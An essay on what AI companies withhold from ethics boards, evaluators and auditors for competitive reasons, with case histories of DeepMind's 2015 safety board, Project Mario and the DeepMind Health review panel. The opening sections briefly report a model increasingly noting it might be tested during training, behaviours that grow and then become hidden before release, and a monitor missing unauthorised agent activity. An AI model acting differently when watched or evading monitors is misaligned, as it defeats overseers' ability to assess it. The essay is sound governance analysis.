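# What AI companies withhold from outside overseers to keep it from competitors

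## Why a company would keep secrets from the people overseeing it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked outsiders to scrutinise their work. Some sat on ethics boards, others tested a model for a few weeks before its release, and in 2026 a few began working inside the companies. An *oversight body* here means any person or group outside a company's management whose task is to scrutinise what the company does.

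An overseer who learns enough to judge whether a company is being careful will usually also learn things that would help a competitor catch up. Training methods, computing budgets, unreleased results and plans are all *competitively sensitive information*. So companies restrict what their overseers may see or what they may repeat, and often both. A Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI describes developers who restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators who lack the information they need (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

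### Who the overseers are and what they need to see

An advisory or ethics board is a group of experts, mostly part-time, who advise management or the directors on matters such as research priorities, partnerships and releases. Advice is most useful before a decision, so the board needs to hear about plans while they are still secret. A review panel has a narrower task, typically examining one product or programme, and needs contracts, records of how the company handles data, and staff who are willing to talk to it. Independent directors sit on the company's governing board without working for its management. They can see more than almost any other outsider, but they owe legal duties to the company and have little freedom to speak in public.

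Hurel and colleagues distinguish levels of access for the evaluators who test the models. With black-box access, an evaluator can only ask a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, which can include the *raw chain of thought*, the unedited text a model writes while reasoning. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Each step up allows more rigorous testing but makes a leak more damaging.

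Government institutes do similar work. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and it argues that state-backed evaluators bring special expertise on national security risks. Auditors have a wider job because they check a whole company's practices against its promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

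The newest kind of overseer is the *embedded assessor*, an outside evaluator who works inside the company for weeks or months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such assessors need the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's o3 model went from mentioning that it might be in a test 2% of the time to more than 20% of the time during one stretch of training. Other worrying behaviors can grow during training and then become hidden before release, so an evaluator who sees only the finished model may miss them. Catching them takes access to intermediate versions of the model and perhaps to its training environments, which are among the things a company would least like a rival to have.

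### What a rival could use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for several developers, sorts the data it holds by sensitivity. Its most sensitive category includes information about architectures and training processes, release dates, and internal incidents (METR, 2026). Charnock and colleagues add unwritten knowledge, such as how a company's engineers improve an AI agent's performance.

Much of what a company keeps secret is short, and a training method can be revealed in one sentence. Model weights, by contrast, are enormous files, and Charnock and colleagues consider training environments mainly a worry when a company shares them in bulk. Suppose a company spends heavily on trying twenty ways to get a model to work reliably on longer tasks, and one of them succeeds. A rival who learns which one can skip the other nineteen. Even learning only that something worked is useful, because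 the rival then knows the search is worth paying for.

An overseer can give such things away without stating them. In a description of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because doing so "reveals information by exclusion". If an evaluator denies having one developer's unreleased model and then declines to comment on another's, the listener can infer that the evaluator may have access to the second. Staff should also avoid saying, outside official statements, that no lab can yet do a particular task. If someone who has seen unreleased models says this, every developer can infer roughly where its competitors stand. The rules also mention the names of calendar events, which appear on displays outside meeting rooms, and bets on public prediction markets.

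### How a secret reaches a competitor

The most direct way a company's secrets could reach a competitor is for an overseer to become one, as Elon Musk did in 2015 when he hosted a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and later co-founded OpenAI.

An overseer can also take a job with a rival and, even acting in good faith, will still know the training methods they learned. Charnock and colleagues suggest a *cooling-off period*, a time after an assignment during which the overseer may not take certain jobs. They cite an American banking rule that puts a one-year ban on certain senior examiners taking pay from banks they have supervised. The precedent fits only loosely, because the rule discourages examiners from going easy on a future employer but does not stop them from carrying secrets to a different bank. Charnock and colleagues make a better point about the company's own employees, who may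 be able to move straight to a competitor. An evaluator under a strict cooling-off clause could be a smaller risk than those employees.

Evaluators who work with several developers at once can reveal one developer's secrets to another without changing jobs. METR's rules are largely a response to this risk. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation may read what the model writes. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interrogations. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

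A company's secrets can reach competitors through the reports that overseers publish as part of their job. A report has to show evidence to persuade anyone, and competitors can read that evidence too.

Finally, thieves can steal from even an honest, discreet overseer. METR described two near-misses from 2026. In March an attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used roughly $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May hackers probed METR's systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models, while a flaw in one public tool exposed some output from sensitive models. METR found no sign that the hackers had noticed the flaw, which an independent security researcher found and reported.

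Moving the overseer into the company's offices helps with the last of these, because credentials and files no longer have to travel over the internet. But it also gives the company less control over what the overseer learns. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone in the building overhears conversations and sees systems unrelated to the assignment, and that employees say more in an informal chat than they would put in a document.

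### How much risk do a few more people add?

As a hypothetical example, suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely. The chance that none of *n* people leaks it that year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 6% for 6 overseers and about 45% for 60.

That is a weaker argument for limiting the number of overseers, or excluding them, than it seems, because employees know the secret too. If 500 employees already know it, the chance of a leak is 99.3% before any outsider is told, and adding six overseers raises it only to 99.4%, so excluding them would barely reduce the risk.

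I would not push the reply too far, though, because it depends on the secret.

On the same assumptions, a plan that only ten executives know has about a 10% risk of leaking, and adding six overseers raises it to 15%. Advisory boards deal with plans like this. The reply also depends on employees being as likely to leak as outsiders. If each employee's yearly risk were 0.01%, the risk from all 500 would be about 5%, and adding six overseers at 1% each would double it to about 10%. Real leaks also aren't independent, since one break-in at an evaluator can expose what its whole staff knows. The reply is strongest for methods that hundreds of researchers use every day.

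Brundage and colleagues note that companies in other industries routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and testing laboratories under controlled terms. Before a merger closes, the parties may confine such information to a "clean room", where every visit is logged and no material may leave. In patent lawsuits, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers and take no copies away. The merger is perhaps the closest parallel, since the would-be buyer is often a competitor.

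### Limits on access and limits on publication

A company that wants to reduce the risk can restrict what the overseer may see (an *access limit*) or what the overseer may tell others about what it has seen (a *publication limit*).

An access limit may lead the overseer to the wrong conclusion or prevent it from reaching one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. Under a publication limit, the overseer may understand the situation well, but everyone else has to trust its conclusions.

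Access limits and publication limits also prevent different leaks. If an overseer never sees a secret, it can't take the secret to a new job or lose it to a hacker. A publication limit only keeps the secret out of the report. To prevent other leaks, the company has to rely on the overseer's security and on a *confidentiality agreement*, a contract that forbids the overseer to pass on what it learns. A company that fears departures and break-ins more than published reports will therefore tend to prefer access limits, which are worse for the quality of oversight.

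Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Publication limits can also vary by audience. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full audit report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version.

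Two METR reviews of Anthropic from the autumn of 2026 show that limits on what reviewers can see can differ greatly from limits on what they can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on a single internal document. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

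### Other reasons to withhold

Companies have several reasons besides competition to keep secrets from overseers. Some information would help criminals, such as the details of how a company confines its AI agents. Some is private, such as the personal data in internal logs and message channels. A company's lawyers may also worry that a court will order it to hand over whatever an overseer writes down, as a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. Other findings are embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a monitoring system that misses unauthorised activity by AI agents after the company has publicly vouched for the system.

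A company can have all of these reasons for withholding a single fact. An unreported security incident might show a rival which safeguards failed, suggest methods to an attacker, matter in a lawsuit and make management look careless. The company can then give a reason that is true but was not the deciding one, and a reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell whether it was.

Someone who has read a redacted passage can better judge whether the company had good reason to withhold it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act against the company's interests. Anthropic had made five redactions, four of them for "intellectual property protection". One of those four contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially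 sensitive. Anthropic gave "public safety" as the reason for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better, though it thought part of one could be released.

In this case, the labels were imprecise and the redactions were mostly defensible. But Anthropic had also told METR things in private correspondence that never appeared in the document, and METR did not review whether each of these omissions was appropriate. Unlike the five redactions, the omissions were not visible to readers of the public version.

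## DeepMind's safety board and the member who co-founded a rival, 2014 to 2019

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg had founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race, reports that the founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but rejected the conditions. Google accepted them and offered $650 million.

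A contract backed the promise, as Hodson first reported in *DeepMind and Google* in 2019. Under this Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology if DeepMind ever built it. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable technology. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

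It seems odd for founders to sit on the board that oversees their own company, but the arrangement makes more sense if the board's main job was to restrain Google. Hodson's sources described a contract that was at least as much about who would own the result of DeepMind's work as about checking on DeepMind. An outsider in 2014 would probably have taken "ethics board" to mean independent experts doing that checking.

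### A board without names

Neither Google nor DeepMind said who was on the board. Within weeks of the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014) complained in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that the lack of information was causing gossip. Google had bought seven robotics companies in a single month, including one with US military contracts, and guesses about its plans for DeepMind ranged from building a robot army to improving search results. Lin and Selinger also asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on an ethics board.

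In *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hassabis described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and said their names would probably come out "shortly". He also hoped to set up an external board shared by several companies. DeepMind still refused to name the internal board's members in January 2017, according to a Guardian article reposted by the Oxford Martin School, and the names were still secret when Hodson wrote two years later.

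Nature World News (2016) reports that when an interviewer asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to pick the board's members without any oversight, he answered that he had said exactly the same thing to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

Competition is a poor explanation for keeping the members' names secret, because a list of names would not help a rival train a model. Publishing the list would have let journalists ask why these people in particular were overseeing DeepMind, which was a difficult question for at least one of them.

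### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met once, on August 14, 2015, in a conference room next to Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk had earlier invested $5 million in DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes the investment as a way to monitor what the company was doing. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise the money to stop the deal. He and a friend spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis, arguing that Page should not control the future of AI. The effort failed, and the sale ended Musk's stake.

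The host of DeepMind's safety board had recently tried to stop the company's new owner from buying it, and Hassabis knew this because he had been on the call.

The longer text of the Times article, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), lists three Google executives at the meeting: Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the chairman, Eric Schmidt. Hassabis and Suleyman attended from DeepMind. Reid Hoffman, an entrepreneur whom Musk knew from PayPal, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, were also there. Counting Musk, five of the eight known attendees worked for Google or DeepMind. Two of the three known outsiders, Musk and Hoffman, funded a competitor within months. There may have been more outsiders, since Isaacson mentions "a few others".

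DeepMind's founders told the group that they were pushing ahead and understood that the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He expected AI to cause an explosion of disinformation and to replace so many jobs that the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth and help provide a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it took away.

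The accounts describe no vote or recommendation. The board never met again, although Google and DeepMind kept referring to an ethics board for years. Most likely, the outside members dropped out and the insiders stayed, since Hassabis spoke of an "internal" board in 2016 and Hodson reported that the founders sat on it. If so, the board had no outside members left to name when critics asked about it in 2016 and 2017.

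The sources disagree about when the council met, which matters for what follows. Isaacson tells the story of the council before he gets to Musk's May 2015 meeting with President Obama, which would put the council in the spring or earlier. Metz and colleagues give an exact day in August and cite three people familiar with the council meeting, so their date is more reliable.

### What Musk did with what he heard

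In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that would compete with Google. Musk and Hoffman were among the backers who pledged $1 billion.

Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), treats the founding of OpenAI as a betrayal. In a passage quoted in *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman came to SpaceX as trusted guests and took advantage of what they learned there to "double-cross" Hassabis. The book draws on extensive interviews with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, and the passage explains why he was angry. It is good evidence of how people at DeepMind saw the founding of OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what Musk intended.

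According to Isaacson, Musk concluded that the council was worthless, so he began hosting dinners to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safe. This is compatible with Mallaby's account, because a meeting can be useless for restraining a company and still teach a competitor something about it.

The founding emails allow a better test. Most of them came out through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *OpenAI email archives*, which compiles them, begins with a message Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the field's top fifty people. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. On June 24 Altman sent a plan for a lab that would create the first general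 AI. It would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, under a governing group of five that included Musk. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

Musk had agreed to help start a rival lab 51 days before the SpaceX meeting, so the meeting can't have given him the idea.

The meeting could still have helped Musk build OpenAI, but neither account of it reports a technical secret. Suleyman had already been making related arguments in public. In an earlier talk, which Business Insider's *Google* covers, he called the debate about extinction a distraction from the core ethics and safety issues. The 2015 emails among OpenAI's founders deal with legal structure, publicity and pay, and never mention anything that DeepMind said at SpaceX. In February 2016, Musk wrote that he was surprised the AI community was taking so long to work out how machines could learn concepts, since it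 didn't sound very hard. He would probably have been more specific if he had learned DeepMind's research methods at the meeting.

OpenAI most needed people. It hired its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, from Google, with a salary of $1.9 million according to Fortune (2023). On the day of the launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. Two months later Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk a list of what competitors were paying, including a DeepMind offer of $250,000 a year to one researcher who thought he could get $300,000. This information was competitively sensitive, and it almost certainly reached OpenAI through the people DeepMind was trying to hire, without the need for a seat on DeepMind's safety board.

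Mallaby's claim is most plausible if Musk learned how serious DeepMind was. He would have heard its leaders describe their plans with Google's money behind them, and watched the two most powerful people at Google dismiss the dangers. Neither is a trade secret, but both could have made him commit more. In November 2015, Musk told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide. The August meeting may have influenced that decision, but it's hard to tell because by then he had several other reasons.

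The emails are also an incomplete record. Lawyers chose many of them as exhibits, some passages are blacked out, and the emails don't cover conversations over dinner.

### Musk's other reasons

Musk testified in April 2026, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). Metz and colleagues place the argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, while Isaacson places it at a party in 2013. If July 2015 is right, the insult also came after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan, so it can't be the whole reason either.

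Mallaby writes that a year after his failed bid for DeepMind, Musk was still bitter and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer took a similar line at the trial, implying in cross-examination that Musk's fears about safety grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge. Musk's attempt to take over OpenAI, after the DeepMind bid failed, fits that reading.

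Musk's fear of Google was also real, and others shared it. Altman's first email was about beating Google, and he hadn't attended any safety board meeting. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) says Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in large part to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote to Brockman in February 2016, and he warned of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years, according to Tokenfeed's *Demis Hassabis lived in Elon Musk's head rent free*. Tokenfeed only summarises the trial, but the emails are consistent with its account.

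On this evidence, OpenAI would very likely have been founded without the safety board. Before Musk hosted the meeting, he already had a grievance against Google, feared DeepMind and had a willing partner.

Musk heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting while he was already helping to plan a competitor, OpenAI. This makes his conduct look worse than if the meeting had shocked him into founding it, since he would then have been an overseer who lost faith in the company and left. It is unclear from the published accounts whether he told anyone in the room about the competitor, but Mallaby describes a double-cross, which suggests that Hassabis, at least, did not know.

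### What might have prevented it

A confidentiality agreement would have helped only a little. A board member would still remember how confident the founders seemed, and it would be hard to prove in court that he had used that impression in deciding how much money to give a competitor. An access limit would have kept DeepMind's plans out of the meeting, but a board that is supposed to oversee AGI needs to know the plans.

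The easiest protection was to choose different people. DeepMind could have asked each member about investments, past bids and current projects, and required them to report any change. The question about past bids would have ruled out Musk. Wealthy technology investors are close to the worst choice for a board like this because, unlike a philosopher such as Ord, they are among the few people who can act on what they hear by starting a company.

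Publishing the board members' names might also have helped, because people who knew that Musk had tried to stop the sale could have objected to his membership. Keeping the names secret probably made DeepMind's other secrets less safe.

On January 2, 2016, Hassabis sent Musk a friendly email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces from the trial record. He congratulated Musk on a rocket landing, then warned that open-sourcing AI, meaning publishing it for anyone to use and change, could be dangerous and would not magically solve the safety problem. Musk forwarded the email to his OpenAI colleagues within minutes. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

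By the time OpenAI was three weeks old, its founders had privately accepted that they would one day have secrets of their own, but they had planned little outside scrutiny of them. Emails from October 2015 in the exhibits listed by The Verge (2026) mention a safety board made up of Altman and Musk. A plan from November, published by OpenAI, would have required the board of directors to consent before the lab released any technology that could endanger humanity. Altman proposed himself, Musk and Sutskever as directors, with two outsiders to join later. Musk was contemptuous of Google's council, on which he had just sat, but the body he was planning had fewer outsiders.

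He has since come to support a version of the SpaceX meeting. In August 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies review each other's most advanced models before release and hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, Fortune reported. Every overseer in that scheme would work for a competitor. It has one advantage over the 2015 board, where only DeepMind had anything to lose. A company that misused what it learned about a rival's model would have to hand over its own model at the next review.

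### Project Mario

With the outside board gone, DeepMind's founders looked for another way to keep AGI out of Google's sole control. According to Mallaby, this effort, known as Project Mario, began as a plan for a new governing board with nine seats. DeepMind and Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, would each fill three seats, and the other three would go to independent members.

The division of votes explains much of what happened next. A majority on the nine-member board was five, so Alphabet's three members would need two more votes from the independents or DeepMind's members. If all three independents sided with DeepMind, Alphabet would lose six to three on the future of a company it wholly owned. DeepMind's members also lacked a majority, so the independents would decide whenever the two sides disagreed.

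By 2016 the plan had reached a term sheet, a short outline of a deal's main points written before the binding contract. Then Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, raised objections. The review of Mallaby's book describes significant tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017. The reviewer thinks Pichai was short-sighted about how far AI could go, and that Page and Brin understood it better but were no longer active enough in the company to balance him.

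Pichai had an obvious reason to care about control, whatever he thought of AGI. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, by Hodson's figures. It spent £200 million on staff that year and earned £54 million by billing other Alphabet companies. Under the nine-seat plan, Alphabet would have kept paying for the research without being sure it could use the results. Any owner would object to that, and would object more strongly as the technology became more valuable.

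Another objection is that the independent members would hold the deciding votes without having invested any money, and they wouldn't bear the cost of blocking a profitable product. They could come to serve one side, or care mostly about their own reputations. After 2015, DeepMind also knew that an outsider might have competing plans, because a member of its safety board had co-founded a rival.

Fear of leaks probably mattered less here than control. Six of the nine members would have been insiders who already had access to DeepMind's secrets, and a contract could have bound the other three to confidentiality. Even if nothing leaked, Alphabet stood to lose power to people it employed.

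The founders then pursued a more ambitious idea, a "global interest company", under which DeepMind would have answered to the world's interests as well as its shareholder's. According to the longer text of the Times article, they tried to break away from Google in 2017, and Google responded by raising pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff. The founders stayed, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had also delayed by two years the date when they could leave with all the money from the original sale.

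DeepMind had some bargaining power because many of its researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Alphabet would rather have them at a semi-independent DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. But if the founders walked out, they would have to find another backer to pay for an enormous amount of computing. Project Mario collapsed, and DeepMind remained a subsidiary. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported in August 2019 that Suleyman was on leave after controversy over some of the projects he had led. He had pushed harder than the other founders for an ethics and safety board.

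### Hassabis's verdict on boards

Hassabis came out of these years with little faith in governance boards, and he had reason to. The first board met once, led to no reported change at Google, and included two people who later backed a competitor. The second would have had real power, but DeepMind's parent company refused to grant it. Anyone who favours such boards has to consider that owners may accept only the ones too weak to stop them.

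The failure of DeepMind's 2015 board is weak evidence against oversight boards in general, because DeepMind never tried a well-designed one. The board's host had a conflict of interest, most of its members were insiders, its membership was secret, and it had no regular schedule. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* treats these features as choices that a company can make well or badly, and argues that the right choices can reduce the risks from AI. Meta, for instance, lets its Oversight Board make binding decisions about what may appear on Facebook and Instagram.

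The comparison with Meta has limits, because giving up the final decision on a deleted post is a far smaller concession for a company than giving up the final decision on AGI. An example from inside DeepMind is more awkward for Hassabis. Schuett credits the company's Institutional Review Committee, which oversees its human rights policy, with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins and one of DeepMind's most important pieces of work. The committee was internal, however, so DeepMind did not have to trust outsiders.

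Better design could have fixed most of what went wrong at SpaceX while revealing almost no secrets. DeepMind ran its health panel differently at the time. The panel, which first met in June 2016, had publicly named members who planned to meet four times a year and publish their findings annually. Better design would not have saved Project Mario, where the two sides disagreed about who should have the final say.

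## The DeepMind Health review panel that signed no confidentiality agreements, 2016 to 2018

While DeepMind was keeping the membership of its safety board secret, it set up a much more open panel to review its medical work. The medical unit, DeepMind Health, opened in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses when a blood test points to acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that causes few symptoms early on.

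In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so it could test the app. New Scientist magazine criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and other outlets followed. Many people feared that Google would add the records to what it already knew about them. Research Professional News describes the review panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project, but DeepMind announced the panel two months before the New Scientist article, so it probably expected the criticism.

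### Nine reviewers and a pledge

Suleyman, who ran DeepMind's applied work, chose the nine reviewers himself. He had not known any of them before, and he wanted people who would "yell at us". They included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist. The members elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair. They worked unpaid to show their independence.

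The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. Members chose their own topics and timetable, and could speak to the press at any time. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the difference. Their one obligation was to publish a report every year, and DeepMind had no say in what they wrote. Suleyman and King (2017) state in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that Suleyman wrote an introduction to the first report before he had read the rest.

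Members signed a short pledge instead of a confidentiality agreement. Suleyman argued that a company that wants people's trust should trust them in return, though he admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing". Their caution was reasonable, because DeepMind had given up the usual legal remedies if a reviewer broke the pledge. It could still complain publicly and stop inviting that reviewer, but otherwise it relied on nine well-known people keeping the pledge to protect their own reputations.

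Burbidge invested in technology companies for a living, which might have worried DeepMind after its experience with Elon Musk. But the panel insisted that every member declare their interests, and it published the declarations, a safeguard that the safety board seems to have lacked.

In return, members could see almost anything inside the health unit except confidential patient data. *Key Q and A for the Media*, a briefing document on the British government's website, mentions two examples, the logs of who had looked at patient records and the software that processed the data.

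In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised the panel's combination of free speech, wide access and an independent budget, and urged other companies to copy it. The panel knew of no other company that had done anything similar.

Streams was unusually easy to be open about, however, because it did not use AI. It displayed alerts on a phone, generated by a standard formula that the English health service had already introduced. A rival who learned exactly how it worked would have learned how to build a good hospital app but nothing about how DeepMind trained its models.

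### The security audit

The reviewers could not judge the security of Streams themselves, so they asked three security companies for quotes and hired First Base Technologies. First Base's analysts spent two weeks examining the app, the interface it used to exchange data with other systems, the servers, and DeepMind's data centre and software development methods. They found 11 vulnerabilities: two in the app, eight in the interface and one in the servers. They rated the server flaw medium and the other ten low.

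The panel published First Base's reports in full and singled out a flaw in how users logged in. Streams did not regularly ask for a password, but kept a token on the device from which a skilled attacker could extract a user's name. The panel recognised that this might have been a deliberate trade-off, since a doctor in an emergency may not have time to type a password.

The medium-level flaw was that any user of a server could alter certain files. In its formal reply, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company argued that this posed no material risk because it tightly controlled server logins, but it promised to reduce the number of such files. The panel had therefore publicly disclosed weaknesses that DeepMind had not finished fixing, which might have helped an attacker slightly but would hardly have helped a competitor.

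In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, his later review of the experiment, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft Health whether it would consider a similar audit. Microsoft told him it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

The panel was less demanding a year later. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the problems and that no further audit was needed that year. But the same report includes DeepMind's account of its progress, which lists several fixes as "planned". One depended on other developers changing open-source software that DeepMind used. The reviewers were free to pay First Base to check again, but they chose to rely on what DeepMind told them.

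### The legal opinion

The panel also needed to know whether DeepMind had broken the law when it received the Royal Free's records. It hired Peter Wainman, a specialist in technology and data law at the firm Mills & Reeve, and asked him four questions:

- Was DeepMind a data controller or a data processor?
- Had it breached the Data Protection Act?
- Had it breached patients' confidence?
- Were the redactions in its published hospital contracts appropriate?

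The distinction between controller and processor mattered most. A controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal responsibility, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions.

DeepMind gave Mills & Reeve unredacted documents and offered to answer its questions. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor for the hospital. He found no evidence that it had violated its contracts or breached confidence, but thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with other data.

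The same week the panel published this, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it supplied the records. The Commissioner also treated DeepMind as a processor, which supports Wainman's advice on the main point.

Huppert writes that the panel would have published the lawyers' conclusions whatever they were, but it published only a summary, which left out the lawyers' answer about redactions. That answer was probably favourable, because the reviewers had read the unredacted contracts and praised DeepMind for redacting so little.

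The privacy campaigners at medConfidential complained that the report answered "none of the obvious questions" about unlawful copying of data. This was harsh on the security audit but fair about the records. Readers would want to know why DeepMind needed the details of 1.6 million people to test an app for kidney injury. Once the lawyers had placed responsibility for the data with the hospital, the Royal Free, the panel declined to comment further on whether testing had broken data protection rules. The panel itself had decided that the hospital's conduct was outside its role.

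### What the reviewers could not learn

DeepMind's Suleyman and King wrote in 2017 of the panel's "full access to our work", and in the panel's report the following year the company called the access "unrestricted". But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2019 that some members had been unable to review DeepMind's full AI research or its strategic plans. One of the newspaper's sources linked this to the lack of confidentiality agreements.

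Huppert says that DeepMind told the reviewers a great deal, and that they had any information they wanted except patient data. But he also writes that the panel "discovered the limits of having had no confidentiality clauses". Members had a right to know what was happening inside DeepMind Health, but they could not hear about Alphabet-level matters or some dealings with others, because those required a confidentiality agreement.

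The two accounts can be reconciled because DeepMind Health was a small part of DeepMind, which was a small part of Alphabet. A reviewer could see nearly everything in the health unit and still know little about research elsewhere in DeepMind or about Alphabet's intentions. The access would have seemed generous to someone judging Streams, but inadequate to someone judging what Google might eventually do with a health business.

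Some evidence suggests that the reviewers did not understand the research well. Quartz, covering the launch of the first report, wrote that they did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data. DeepMind may have withheld the details, but the members may also have lacked the background to follow them. They came mostly from medicine, politics and business, and had already admitted that they could not assess the app's security without help.

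The lack of confidentiality agreements would restrict reviewers' access to some secrets but not others, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a company would lose £10 million if a plan became public, and it thinks a reviewer who has signed nothing has a 5% chance of revealing it. Telling the reviewer then has an expected cost of £500,000. A confidentiality agreement that lowers the chance to 1% reduces the expected cost to £100,000. If the company values the reviewer's advice at £200,000, it will share the plan only with a reviewer who has signed. For a minor flaw in a hospital app, where publication might cost a few thousand pounds, the agreement makes almost no difference.

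Trust was probably not the only obstacle. When Alphabet negotiates with a partner or a company it might buy, it usually has to promise to share the other side's information only with people bound to secrecy. So even if Alphabet had trusted Huppert completely, it might have been unable to tell him about such a deal. He seems to mean this when he writes that agreements were needed "for other reasons".

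DeepMind shared some sensitive material with the reviewers without a confidentiality agreement. They read the unredacted hospital contracts, and in 2018 they had detailed conversations about how the health unit might make money. They also saw letters between DeepMind, the Royal Free and two data protection authorities. One of those letters leaked to the press, but at least four organisations were party to the correspondence, and the panel did not say who leaked it.

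### Warning about Alphabet without seeing its plans

In its second report, in June 2018, the panel followed up the first year's concerns and set out 12 principles for judging the company. It also looked at the unit's business model and ties to Alphabet. The reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet ordered it to break a promise, and what would happen to its commitments if its managers left. They recommended that the unit find ways to make its public promises last even where they were not legally binding.

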